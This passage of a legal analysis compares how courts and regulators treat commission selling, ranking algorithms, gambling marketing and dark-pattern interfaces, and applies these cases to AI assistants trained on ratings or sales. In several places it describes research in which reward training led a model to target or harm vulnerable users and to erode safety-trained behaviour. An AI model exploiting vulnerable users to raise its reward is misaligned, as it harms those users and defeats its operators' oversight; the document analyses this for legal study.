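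The triple deduction also shows a weakness shared by sales commissions and AI training. Suppose a salesperson earns $50 on an improper sale and has $150 deducted if caught. Ignoring the threat of dismissal, the sale still pays on average if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. A model trained with the same rewards and penalties would have the same incentive, and training could make detection less likely by favouring subtler pressure.

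The comparison fails in other respects. An Optus salesperson could see that a customer was struggling and decide what to do, and courts routinely treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer. No court has established that a company likewise knows what its model has processed. People also have consciences and reputations, so many will refuse to cheat a disabled customer whatever the commission. A training reward does not have to overcome such resistance, because it can change a model's behaviour directly, including behaviour learned in safety training, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

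Optus could change its staff's incentives by announcing a new pay scheme. But a new reward formula has no effect on a trained model until someone retrains it, and the operator may be unable to do that if another company built the model.

Some differences make a case against the software easier. Optus could try to blame rogue staff for the misconduct at its 16 stores, but copies of one model with the same instructions share the same tendencies. A company can also test its assistant on thousands of paired messages before any customer uses it, which it could never do with a sales force. But commission selling has a long record of scandals, while the evidence that rewards teach assistants to target vulnerable users is recent and comes from simulations. A court would therefore probably find the danger of commissions foreseeable more readily than the danger of a reward based on user satisfaction.

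### Reading a company's intention from its systems

Judges usually decide what a company intended by finding a person whose thoughts count as the company's. This works badly when responsibility is spread across many employees, and it fails when nobody had the relevant thought. Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes instead that a company shows what it intends by the systems it adopts and keeps operating. On this theory, a court can infer the company's purpose from how a system is built and what the company keeps using it for.

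Justices Gordon and Edelman both used Bant's work in the college case. Edelman wrote that a court can attribute the actions of automated processes to a company if they arise from a system built with the authority of the people who control the company. The court need not find any individual who intended the result.

Edelman limited intention to what someone chooses as a goal or as a means to it, so a result was not intended merely because it was foreseeable. A fugitive who flies from London to Manchester to escape pursuit intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place they want to be. In the same way, the college intended to enrol more unsuitable students, because that was how its revised system would make more money.

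It is unclear how this applies to learned targeting. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, harming gameable users was a means to higher ratings, and training reinforced the behaviour for that reason. Edelman would assess a system's intention as though the system were a person, and on that approach the targeting could count as intended. The counterargument is that intention requires a choice, and the system's builders chose only to seek good ratings. Edelman did not need to settle this, because the college's managers had deliberately removed the controls.

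Gordon's version relies partly on the idea that some businesses make sense only if they exploit people. A firm that could not profit without vulnerable customers can hardly claim that it never thought about them. This fits the college, which after the change earned about 85% of its fees from people who never logged in. The idea does not fit a business whose assistant gets slightly higher ratings by harming a small minority of users, because that business would do almost as well without exploiting them, and its design is therefore weak evidence that it had them in mind.

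Bant's theory becomes more useful once a company has evidence of the harm. If a firm sees that its distressed customers are getting worse advice and leaves the assistant running, a court can infer intention from that decision. OpenAI started withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which is evidence against such an intention. The theory's drawback is that a company could try to appear innocent by not measuring anything. The statute limits that tactic by letting judges consider what was foreseeable as well as what the company knew.

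The theory's authority is also uncertain. Justice Steward agreed with Gordon's reasons for condemning the college, but Gageler and Jagot reached the same result without relying on Bant's theory. They held that the regulator did not have to prove that the college intended the misconduct. Their approach is probably more promising for learned targeting, because a court would not have to find an intention where there may be none.

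### An algorithm that ranked hotels

Australian courts have applied the ban on misleading conduct, which does not require intent, to a company's use of an algorithm. Trivago, a hotel comparison website, advertised that it would help people find the best price for a room. For each hotel, its algorithm chose one offer to display most prominently, and gave significant weight to how much the booking site would pay Trivago for a click. In about two thirds of listings, the prominent offer was not the cheapest. In *ACCC v Trivago* (2020), the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers, and a full bench upheld the decision later that year. Trivago's penalty was $44.7 million.

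The court heard experts on how Trivago's ranking worked and compared what the company had told consumers with what the algorithm did. It did not have to decide whether anyone at Trivago wanted people to overpay. The case would also be fairly easy under Bant's theory, because Trivago had built the payments into the ranking.

If the algorithm had learned by itself to favour expensive rooms, the advertisements would have been just as misleading. A company that says its assistant is on the customer's side therefore takes a legal risk whether or not it knows what the assistant has learned. But this reasoning applies only where there is a false impression. An assistant that openly encourages a gambler to place another bet may do serious harm without misleading anyone about the odds or its own role.

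### The programmer's state of mind

Singapore's Court of Appeal took a different approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute between businesses. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault at Quoine cut off the supply of market prices, the program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, arguing that they were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it.

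No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority considered what the programmer had known or believed from writing the program until the trades took place. The programmer had set the extreme prices in case market data was missing. B2C2 won because the programmer had not foreseen that someone would trade at those prices by mistake, and had not tried to take advantage of such a mistake.

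This test would nearly always favour the company if it were applied to learned targeting. The engineers who wrote the reward knew nothing about the individual customers and may never have considered vulnerability. They would be at risk only if they knew that this kind of training tends to produce exploitation. The majority's reasoning also depended on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what its programmer had told it to do. That reasoning is a poor fit for an assistant that has learned its behaviour from feedback, because its engineers may be as surprised by what it does as anyone else.

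Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. A court could similarly ask what an honest manager would think after reading an assistant's conversations with distressed customers. This test would work even when nobody designed the behaviour, but it would judge the company by knowledge that nobody there had at the time.

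### Objections to the standard

Even judges who apply the Australian statute complain that it is vague. In the college case, Edelman repeated a remark that calling something unconscionable is about as useful as the category "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist. The split over Kobelt's store gives this complaint some support, since seven judges considered the same facts and divided almost evenly. A developer would find it hard to say confidently in advance whether a reward formula is lawful.

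Steward would limit the standard by requiring a grave degree of "moral obloquy", or moral blame, and found enough of it in the college's conduct. On this view, a court would find it much harder to condemn an assistant that learned to exploit people without anyone noticing, because the company's worst failing might be carelessness.

Felstead (2022) argues for a different rule, a ban on unfair conduct, partly because traders would then consider their practices more carefully. A government review decided in 2017 that the law on unconscionability did not need reform, reasoning that the courts were settling on a consistent approach and had rejected moral obloquy as a requirement. The High Court decided Kobelt's case two years later. New Zealand nevertheless modelled its 2021 ban on unconscionable conduct on Australia's. Chan's *Unconscionable Conduct in the Fair Trading Amendment Act 2021* argues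 that Australia's long-standing difficulties were a strong reason to choose a different standard.

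## Gambling: what an operator must know about its customer

An online bookmaker can have millions of customers whom no employee has met, whereas Kobelt knew most of the people whose bank cards he held. But the bookmaker records every bet, and those records often show that a customer is losing control. Since 2025, English judges have ruled several times on how much a gambling company is responsible for what it knows, or could find out, about a compulsive customer.

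### A gambler who ticked the boxes

RTM, whose name the courts keep secret, was a compulsive gambler who had overcome the problem by early 2019. For about two years before that, he bet with Sky Betting and Gaming. The company profiled him, mainly from his betting transactions, and sent him targeted offers. SBC News (2026) reports that he lost £45,000 on the company's platform. He sued, arguing that the marketing had fed his compulsion and increased his losses.

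RTM's claim relied on data protection law. A company that handles personal data in the UK must do so fairly and have a lawful basis. Sky Betting mainly relied on his consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company must prove it. Separate regulations require consent for marketing emails and for cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors.

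Sky Betting could point to three occasions when RTM had apparently agreed:

| Date | What he did | What he said about it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner | He never opened the cookie policy |
| 26 July 2017 | Did something that switched on direct marketing | He did not recall opting in |
| 6 April 2018 | Ticked four boxes to accept new terms and a privacy notice, and kept his marketing preferences | He had no memory of it, and would have ticked the boxes to make the text go away |

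### Consent that came from a craving

The High Court in London, a trial court unlike Australia's High Court, ruled for RTM in January 2025. Mrs Justice Collins Rice first considered what RTM had actually understood and wanted. If that fell short of real consent, she would consider whether he had still freely chosen to go ahead, like someone who knows there is a privacy notice but chooses not to read it. Finally, she considered how well the company's records proved either.

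She thought the 2018 process was good enough to show that most people who ticked the boxes had made a real choice, but RTM had not. He ticked them to get to the next bet, so his consent was not freely given. She admitted that the decision might be a close one.

Collins Rice did not find that Sky Betting had grounds to know about the gambler's addiction, and her approach did not require such a finding. A bookmaker with excellent consent forms would still break the law whenever a sufficiently compulsive gambler ticked the boxes. She accepted this consequence, calling it an "irreducible minimum risk" for a company that chooses to rely on consent. This came close to making a firm that uses software to pick its marketing targets liable for the effect of its marketing, regardless of what it knew or could have known.

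### Judging consent by outward conduct

On 21 April 2026 the Court of Appeal, in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), reversed the decision. Lord Justice Warby held, and the other two judges agreed, that consent is something a person does. The legislation defines it as an "indication" of wishes, such as ticking a box. Whether the indication was informed or freely given depends on what the company told the customer, what choice it offered and the general relationship between them. A court does not have to find out what the customer was thinking, or whether an addiction had impaired their ability to choose.

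Warby reasoned that if consent depended on a customer's state of mind, no business could design a system that reliably obtained it, and that this problem would extend well beyond gambling. A wine merchant could not rule out that a customer was an alcoholic, and no website can tell whether a blackmailer is standing behind the person at the keyboard. He also objected on principle, because English law generally holds adults to unwise and even irrational decisions if they have the mental capacity to make them. RTM had that capacity, and Collins Rice had accepted that RTM wanted the marketing and perhaps craved it.

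The judge also made a procedural error. RTM's lawyers had never argued that his addiction invalidated his consent. She devised the three-part test herself, and Sky Betting had no proper chance to answer it.

Under the objective test, a pre-ticked box still does not count as consent, and neither does a form that misleads people about whether they can refuse. Sky Betting accepted that its method of obtaining consent to cookies before the 2018 changes was inadequate. Judges can also consider the kind of people a business deals with, so a bookmaker may need especially simple wording. But these rules protect customers as a group and give no extra protection to an individual customer who is in trouble.

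Surprisingly, the judgment means that a bookmaker's knowledge of a customer's gambling addiction does not, by itself, invalidate the customer's consent to its marketing. Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had both proposed a compromise under which consent could fail if the company knew, or ought to have known, that a customer had a gambling problem. The Court of Appeal rejected it. Warby thought it would require inquiries into both the customer's and the company's states of mind, and could force a company to prove that it had no reason to suspect anything. He also found nothing in the definition of consent about the company's state of mind.

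### The question of fairness

Warby suggested other ways the law might protect vulnerable gamblers. If a customer tells the company about a condition that raises real doubt about their ability to choose, ticking a box later might not be "unambiguous" consent. It might also be unfair to process a customer's data when the company "knew or should have known" that something had overridden their will. In deciding that, a court could consider whether the company had broken a Gambling Commission code meant to protect vulnerable people.

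These remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they do not bind other judges. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) nevertheless warned companies that the remarks may have made a different line of argument possible. The remarks would make constructive knowledge relevant again, though as part of a different requirement, in a case from which Warby had just excluded it.

RTM may find the suggestion hard to use. His existing complaints of unfairness are about Sky Betting's privacy notices. He says they promised that the company would rely on consent, which it did not have, and failed to make its purposes clear. Neither complaint depends on what the company knew about his gambling, so he would probably have to amend his case. The Court of Appeal did not rule on his other claim, that his data revealed an addiction and therefore deserved the stricter protection that applies to health information.

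Companies can sometimes process data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Sky Betting's barrister had conceded at trial that a gambling business cannot rely on this to market to a problem gambler if it has grounds to know that the person is one. If a bookmaker lacks valid consent, its case may therefore still depend on what it could tell about the customer.

The appeal judges said that the case would have to go back to the High Court, but wanted further argument about how much of it. RTM then applied to the Supreme Court, which gave permission for part of his appeal on 28 September 2026. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), the issues are whether consent has a subjective element and two procedural questions, namely when the Court of Appeal may decide an issue without hearing one side on it and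 when it may send a case back to a different judge. The fairness claims were still undecided when the case left the Court of Appeal. The objective test remains the law unless the Supreme Court changes it.

### A model that infers addiction

Suppose a bookmaker lets a model decide who gets a free bet and when, and trains it to increase deposits. Compulsive gamblers respond to free bets more than other people do, so the model learns to send them more free bets without any employee looking at an individual profile.

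Under the objective test, the model's inference has no effect on consent. The model makes the inference after the customer has ticked the box, and the inference is not part of anything the two sides said to each other. This would hold even if the model put the probability of addiction at 99%, or if a manager had read the score.

The customer could still argue that the consent was not informed. Customers who read a privacy notice about "offers tailored to you" have arguably not been told that software will find the moments when they struggle to stop. This argument fits the objective test because it concerns the wording of the notice, and customers with no gambling problem could make it too. It would be awkward for a company that does not know what its model has learned, because the company cannot describe that in a notice.

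If judges adopt Warby's suggestion about fairness, much will depend on how the engineers built the system. Some models produce an explicit risk score for each customer, which any authorised employee could look up. A company would struggle to argue that it could not have been expected to know what its own records contained. But other models may only choose which offer to send. Such a model may have learned to respond to deposits made at four in the morning, or just after a heavy loss, even though nothing in the system labels those customers as addicted. To discover the pattern, the company would have to compare the customers who get the most offers with those who show signs of harm.

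A customer who tells a bookmaker's chat assistant that they cannot stop gambling has probably made this known to the bookmaker, in Warby's sense, even if no human reads the message. A business that invites customers to deal with its software instead of its staff cannot easily claim that it is not responsible for the software's conversations. But Warby was not considering chatbots, and another judge might want evidence that the information had reached a person.

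### Two claims against Betfair

Gamblers have also sued over their losses and the harm they suffered, and those cases have depended on what the company knew. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal dismissed a claim by Gibson, a former Betfair customer who said the company knew or ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), all five of his grounds of appeal depended on this. Gibson had shown Betfair evidence of considerable wealth, appeared able to afford his losses and actively hid his disorder. The judges agreed that Betfair did not know and could not have known about it.

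He had also argued that bets taken in breach of the regulator's licence conditions were void, so Betfair had to return his money. The court did not need to decide this, but according to CMS, another law firm, one of the judges thought accepting the argument would cause chaos. Any losing gambler could reclaim a stake by finding a breach of the rules, and winners might have to give back their winnings.

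The second case followed Luke Ashton's death by suicide in April 2021. According to Claims Journal's *UK’s Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers* (2026), his family alleged that by encouraging him to bet, Betfair had worsened a gambling disorder and contributed to his death. Betfair denied this. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim because the evidence did not establish that he had a gambling disorder or that Betfair could have foreseen a psychiatric injury.

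Andrews (2026), in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care*, summarises the judge's test. Psychiatric injury is likely to be foreseeable only if the operator is on notice of a diagnosis of gambling disorder, or if the customer's behaviour is so extreme that it shows a total lack of control. Andrews writes for the barristers' chambers that represented Betfair's operating company, and the lawyer Evans (2026) interviewed for *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* is from Wiggin, which acted for Sky Betting against RTM. Andrews and the Wiggin lawyer therefore both speak from the industry's side, but the test does look narrow.

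That standard would be especially hard to meet with a model's output, which is only a probability. Suppose 2% of a bookmaker's customers have a gambling disorder, and its software flags 80% of them along with 5% of everybody else. Of every 1,000 customers, it would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 49. Only about a quarter of the flagged customers would have the disorder, even though the software is fairly accurate. A flag is much less certain than a diagnosis, and many of the people it correctly identifies will not have shown a total lack of control, but it would still be a very good reason not to send a customer a free bet.

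### The casino and the high roller

Australian judges had already set a demanding standard in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013). Harry Kakavas lost A$20.5 million playing baccarat at Crown's casino in Melbourne between June 2005 and August 2006. Crown had attracted him with favours such as the use of a private jet and rebates on his losses. He argued that Crown had exploited his pathological urge to gamble, and that this was unconscionable under the judge-made doctrine.

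The High Court of Australia unanimously rejected the claim. Kakavas had bargained hard over the terms on which he played, and could stay away when he did not like them. The judges did not accept that his condition prevented him from protecting his own interests in his dealings with Crown. They also held that a claimant had to prove actual knowledge of a weakness, or the kind of wilful ignorance that courts treat as equivalent, and not merely that Crown ought to have known. The court said that exploitation of this kind requires a "predatory state of mind", and that indifference to the customer's interests is not enough.

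The *Kakavas* rule is almost the reverse of the CFPB's withdrawn 2023 statement, which treated indifference to customers' bad outcomes as a sign of abusive conduct. The difference matters a great deal for learned targeting, because managers who reward a model for deposits alone may not care whether a customer is placing small bets for fun or gambling away a pension. Under *Kakavas*, they would be safe from liability until somebody told them what the model was doing, or until they suspected it and deliberately avoided checking.

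The court's position is defensible. Every casino profits from its customers' losses, and the judges were reluctant to call a lawful business predatory merely for profiting this way. But Crown's staff met Kakavas and formed a view of him, whereas no employee may ever do so when software awards the bonuses. A claim would be more promising under Australia's statutory ban on unconscionable conduct, which lets judges consider what was foreseeable.

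### Rules that require the company to look

The Gambling Commission, which licenses operators in Great Britain, requires online gambling companies to monitor customers for problems from the moment they open an account. Under rules it tightened in 2022 and 2023, companies must at least track how much customers spend and in what pattern, how long they play, what they say when they contact the company, and whether they use tools such as deposit limits.

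Each company decides what it will treat as a strong indicator of harm. When one appears, the company must respond promptly through an automated process and stop sending the customer marketing and new bonuses. A person must then review how the automated process worked in that customer's case, and the customer must be able to contest the decision.

These rules solve much of the problem of a model that no employee supervises. The licence requires the company to check on its customers, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody looked. A bonus system that sends its best offers to people who bet all night would put the company in breach even if its engineers never thought about addiction. The weak point is that companies set their own thresholds, and a firm that sets them too high will identify fewer customers it has to leave alone.

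In March 2022 the Commission had already penalised Sky Betting £1.17 million for sending promotions to vulnerable people. The company had emailed an offer of free spins on its Sky Vegas site in November 2021 to 41,395 customers who had excluded themselves from gambling and 249,159 who had opted out of marketing. People who exclude themselves have asked the company not to let them gamble, usually because they have trouble stopping, so the offer was especially likely to harm them.

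Sky Betting had these people's names on file, and its systems sent them the offer anyway. The Commission did not have to show that anyone at the company wanted to tempt them back. Under a similar approach to AI, a company would have to act on whatever it has stored about its customers, whether or not a human has read it. However, the penalty was only about £4 for each customer on those two lists, which may not worry a large bookmaker much.

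A regulator's penalty also does not compensate the gambler. In the Ashton case, the family argued that the regulatory rules should help define what Betfair owed its customers in negligence. The judge disagreed. According to Andrews, he reasoned that the rules cover a much wider range of harm and are too imprecise to decide civil claims, and that Parliament had kept breach of them separate from civil liability. Warby, in his remark about fairness, thought a court could consider a breach of the Commission's code in a data protection claim. The two positions are compatible because data protection law already imposes a duty of fairness, whereas Ashton's family wanted the court to recognise a new duty. A gambler with evidence of profiling may therefore do better to sue over the use of the data than over the losses.

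### Baltimore's case against the bonuses

In the United States, the city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest online sports betting companies, in April 2025. The city alleges that the companies use the data they collect to identify people with gambling problems and target them with bonuses and personal attention instead of helping them stop. Baltimore sued under its consumer protection ordinance, so its case does not depend on whether a gambler validly consented to marketing or could prove a psychiatric injury.

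The complaint alleges deliberate targeting, the most serious accusation the city could make and the one that requires the most evidence. A betting company can reply that it rewards heavy customers as an airline rewards frequent flyers, and that a system designed to find loyal customers will inevitably pick up some who are addicted. That reply will be weak if the companies' internal documents show that staff knew which bonuses kept compulsive gamblers betting. If the documents show only a model that predicts who will respond to a bonus, the city would do better to rely on the federal definition of unfairness, which does not require intent.

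The main dispute would then be whether gamblers could reasonably have avoided the harm. The companies could argue that anyone can ignore a free bet or close an account. That is true for most customers, and it is roughly what the Australian judges said about Kakavas. The argument is much less convincing when a company's software has selected someone because they accepted nearly every offer it sent them.

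## Fortnite and Amazon Prime: interfaces tuned by testing

The betting software in Baltimore's complaint chooses which customers get an offer. Many online businesses also use data to choose what the offer looks like. They show two versions of a page to different visitors and keep the one that sells more. Designers call this A/B testing, and large websites do it constantly.

Suppose a shop tests two checkout pages on 100,000 people each. On the first page, 2,000 join its paid delivery club. The second has a bigger "free delivery" button and a fainter link for declining, and 2,600 join. The shop adopts the second page. The extra 600 may have noticed an offer they liked, or thought they were choosing free delivery for that one order. The number of sign-ups is the same either way, and the shop may never check which happened.

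Training an assistant on ratings or sales works much like A/B testing an interface, because the variants that get the best results are kept. But designers have seen every page they test because they drew it, whereas a model generates its own variants, too many for anyone to read. A model can also learn to treat different customers differently, while an ordinary A/B test picks one version for everyone.

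### Unwanted charges in Fortnite

Fortnite is free to play, and its maker, Epic Games, earns money by selling outfits and dances for players' characters. In a complaint announced in December 2022, the FTC alleged that the game's confusing and inconsistent buttons led players to make unintended purchases, sometimes with a single press. In the phone version, the purchase button was very close to the preview button, according to the National Law Review. Epic also saved card details by default, and until 2018 children could make further purchases with a parent's saved card without new consent.

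The FTC alleged that Epic ignored more than a million complaints and deliberately made its cancel and refund features harder to find, as PC Gamer's *Epic slammed with half a billion dollars in FTC fines* reports. When customers disputed a charge with their card company, Epic locked their accounts. Epic settled for $245 million, all for refunds, and the final order bars it from charging anyone through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent. It paid another $275 million over children's privacy.

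The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Two Epic Cases from the FTC*, compares the Fortnite case to older ones against Apple, Google and Amazon over children's in-app purchases. "Dark patterns" was a new label for conduct the FTC had been challenging as unfair for years.

### The American unfairness test

Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994, drawing on a 1980 FTC policy statement. A practice meets the test if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

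An unwanted outfit costs a few dollars, but under the 1980 statement a small harm to many people can be substantial. Purely emotional harm usually does not count, which could be a problem in cases about companion apps. Players could not reasonably avoid charges triggered by an accidental button press, and parents could not avoid charges they did not know about. One-press buying is convenient, but if Epic had added a confirmation step, it would have lost little beyond sales to people who did not want to buy.

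That last comparison would be harder with an assistant that helps most people. Its developer could argue that good service to 98% of users outweighs harm to the other 2%. The FTC could reply that the practice at issue is only the harmful advice, which benefits nobody, and that the developer could remove it and keep the rest. That reply depends on the developer being able to remove the harmful advice, and the filters that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked.

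The 1980 statement also explains why avoidability matters. The FTC generally expects consumers to protect themselves by shopping around, and steps in when a seller hinders their free choice. One of its examples is a repairer who takes an appliance apart and refuses to reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract. Another is a seller who exercises "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as someone promoting fraudulent cures to cancer patients. This second example is the nearest the general American test comes to a vulnerability rule, but it involves fraud, so it only modestly supports a case against an assistant that pressures desperate people without lying to them.

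None of the three conditions depends on the company's intent. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) involved a website that let people create and send cheques without properly verifying that the bank account was theirs. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. The company blamed the fraudsters, but a federal appeals court held that the Act does not require actual knowledge of the harm. A business can cause an injury by making other people's schemes easier, if the injury was a predictable consequence of its actions.

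Because the harm must be "predictable", what a firm should have known still matters to some extent. A developer could argue that nobody could have predicted the particular trick its assistant learned. That argument seems weaker than it would have been for Neovi, because an assistant's advice is part of the company's own service, while Neovi was answering for crimes committed by outsiders. But Neovi had received many complaints, so the court was not judging a company unaware of the harm. States have similar unfairness laws, and some have begun to use them against chatbot makers.

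### Pressure on children in the Netherlands

The American case mainly concerned people who bought unintentionally or whose children bought without permission. The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, was more concerned with children who meant to buy but whom Epic had rushed into it. ACM's *Decision of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2023), which it published in 2024, covers the year from December 2020.

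Fortnite's shop offered 30 to 90 items at a time, out of thousands. A timer counted down from 24 hours. When it ended, some items vanished and others stayed, and players could not tell in advance which would. Labels such as "rare" and "legendary" reflected an item's price more than how often it was on sale. Some timers were false. Of 60 sets based on characters and brands from outside the game, half stayed on sale for longer than 24 hours. Officials tracked the exact duration for 14 of them and found an average of 15 days.

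| What Epic did | Rule it broke | Did ACM have to show an effect on children's decisions? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 24-hour timers on sets that stayed for longer | Ban on false claims of limited availability | No | €562,500 fine |
| Told children to "Get it now" or "Grab it" | Ban on directly urging children to buy | No | €562,500 fine |
| Combined a changing, confusing range with a 24-hour timer | Professional diligence | Yes | Binding instruction to change the shop |

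The two bans come from the EU directive's list of practices that are always unfair. The ban on false time limits refers to the purpose of getting an immediate decision, but ACM relied on what the timers did and cited no evidence of what Epic's staff had wanted.

The third violation is the most relevant to adaptive assistants, because no specific rule forbade any part of it. A shop may change its stock every day, and the timers in this part of the shop were accurate. ACM held that the combination fell short of professional diligence, which it said rules out exploiting known pitfalls of consumer behaviour. It also had to show material distortion, meaning that the design could noticeably limit children's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to buy things they otherwise would not have. An assistant could fail the same test through a series of remarks that are each harmless on their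 own.

ACM judged all this from a child's perspective. Epic replied that it aimed the game at a particular age range and not specifically at children. Under Article 5(3), however, it is enough that a trader could reasonably foresee the effect on a vulnerable group. ACM pointed to the cartoon style, the age rating of 12 and over, and the licensed toys and school supplies. It also took Epic's parental controls, which limited playing time and chat but not purchases, as a sign that Epic knew children were playing.

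The toys alone made it hard to deny that the game attracted children, so other companies would be wrong to conclude from this case that safeguards are dangerous because they prove what a company knew. Epic also pointed out that nobody had exact figures for how many Dutch children played, and ACM answered that the lack of figures did not make the risk unforeseeable. The same answer would apply to a company that has never counted its assistant's vulnerable users.

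The evidence of distortion was weaker. ACM relied on research linking scarcity to a fear of missing out, and this fear to impulse buying. Epic objected that several studies showed only correlations, that one was a thesis based on online comments, and that another source was an article for readers aged 8 to 15. ACM conceded much of this but found that the studies together made the effect plausible. It also gave little weight to the lack of complaints, because children and parents mostly do not notice such influence.

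The Rotterdam District Court upheld the sanctions on 14 January 2026, according to ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam* (2026). Epic had not contested the finding on false timers or the size of the fines. The consumer-law blog post *Dutch court upholds Fortnite fine for UCPD violations* (2026) explains that the judges required only that the design's influence on children be sufficiently plausible, not proven. Epic could appeal to a higher tribunal, but there appear to be no public reports that it did.

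This standard is lenient on regulators. Paired messages like those of Jiang and colleagues would give an enforcer better evidence that an assistant treats users unequally than ACM had of Fortnite's effect on children. The messages alone would not show that anyone followed the assistant's advice.

### When the average consumer has biases

ACM could rely on the age of Fortnite's players. A regulator protecting ordinary adults usually has to show that a practice would distort the decisions of the average consumer, whom the law assumes to be observant and circumspect. Companies could argue that a big orange button would not mislead such a person.

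In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Italian bank that had offered customers a personal loan and unrelated insurance at the same time. Italy's competition authority thought this could make people believe they had to buy the insurance to get the loan. The court kept the usual definition of the average consumer but held that this consumer can still have cognitive biases, such as choosing differently depending on how a seller frames the options.

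The ruling gives enforcers limited help. An authority must still show that, in the circumstances, the practice was likely to materially distort a reasonably careful person's decision; citing a bias from a psychology textbook is not enough. The court also refused to treat the joint offer as unfair in every case. But if an assistant gets better results by framing a loan as "taking control", its operator can no longer argue that the average consumer is immune to framing.

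### How much design changes decisions

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured the effect of such designs in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They offered a representative sample of American adults a data protection plan that was free at first and then had a monthly fee. Participants believed the offer was real. In the group that could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted.

A second group saw mild dark patterns. The accept button was marked "recommended", and people who wanted to decline had to click "Other options" and then say they did not want to protect their data. In this group, 25.8% accepted. A third group also had to wait through several screens of warnings and answer a confusingly worded question, and 41.9% accepted. This more aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one did not.

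Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones. A firm that tests for sales and also watches complaints will tend to settle on mild pressure, which raises sales without annoying many people. It may then take the most money from less educated customers, even though it shows everyone the same page and even if nobody at the firm has thought about education. Article 5(3) does not list low education, though a court might be able to treat some of its effects as credulity.

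In a second experiment, which offered adults a data protection plan, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to declining increased sales the most. Messages telling people to act now did not increase sales. This result counts against ACM's case, which depended heavily on time pressure, but does not refute it, because those adults were in a very different position from children who want an outfit their friends will see. It does suggest that a plausible effect can turn out to be small or absent when measured.

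### What Amazon's tests showed it knew

Amazon Prime is a subscription that includes fast delivery and video. In its *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), the FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people who did not know they were subscribing, then made it hard for them to cancel. Amazon judged its Prime department by the number of subscribers, much as a model in training is judged by one reward score. One employee complained that colleagues congratulated each other on changing a headline's colour but did not notice that "we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for".

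According to the complaint, Amazon surveyed people who had cancelled and learned that some had never meant to join. An internal memo advised against making the sign-up clearer because of the "shock" to business performance. In December 2020, executives reversed changes that would have helped prevent accidental sign-ups. The company called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem.

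Judge John Chun ruled on part of the case five days before trial, in *Order* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025). The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires sellers of online subscriptions to disclose the terms before they take a customer's billing details. Amazon took the billing details first, which was enough to violate the Act regardless of intent.

An executive is personally liable only if they took part in the conduct or could control it, and also knew of the misrepresentations, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or deliberately avoided learning it. The FTC does not have to prove intent to defraud. Judge Chun held that if the FTC proved Amazon's violations, no reasonable jury could clear two of the executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani. Lindsay knew that changes to the sign-up button had reduced unwanted enrolments, and Ghani had received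 a memo acknowledging that some members had been unaware of joining. The judge left the case against a third executive, Russell Grandinetti, to the jury.

A company's test can therefore become evidence against it. If a clearer button reduces accidental sign-ups and the company goes back to the old one, it has trouble claiming that it did not know why the old button produced more sign-ups.

Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury could decide the remaining issues, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). It neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Willkie, 2025), but agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that the conduct had affected 35 million people, so the refunds work out at about $43 each, or roughly three months of Prime. Lindsay and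 Ghani paid nothing but have to comply with the order for three years.

In Amazon's favor, several employees testified that few people had joined by accident, and the company had a team whose job was to reduce shoppers' frustrations. Still, the documents probably made the settlement larger. The FTC Act allows this kind of civil penalty only when a company actually knew its conduct was unlawful, or when a court can fairly infer that knowledge from the circumstances. Without the documents, the FTC could still have sought an order and refunds, but the $1 billion penalty would have been harder to justify.

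### The defence that every shop persuades

Amazon argued that its designs were common. Its evidence suggested that a shopper who sees a blue "No thanks" link beside an orange "free trial" button will understand what each does, and that other subscription services have similar cancellation pages. Chun thought a reasonable jury could accept this. He found Amazon's argument that the statute was too vague to follow less persuasive, since Amazon had earlier called it "facially clear".

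Epic made a similar argument in the Netherlands. ACM had objected to false timers in its published guidelines, so Epic argued that accurate ones must be allowed. ACM replied that its examples were not meant to be complete. This is reasonable as law, but a designer could fairly complain that it is hard to know in advance which combinations of lawful features will be unlawful.

The defence is right that the law allows persuasion and that testing by itself harms nobody. A shop may well find that its clearest page sells best. But a company is at fault if it keeps the winning version without caring why it won, since it can find out fairly easily by asking new customers whether they meant to buy, or by checking whether they use what they bought. In the Prime case, there was evidence that many people who started to cancel, but neither finished nor clicked a button to keep their membership, used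 none of the benefits for the next 90 days. The cancellation pages probably had not persuaded all of them that Prime was worth keeping.

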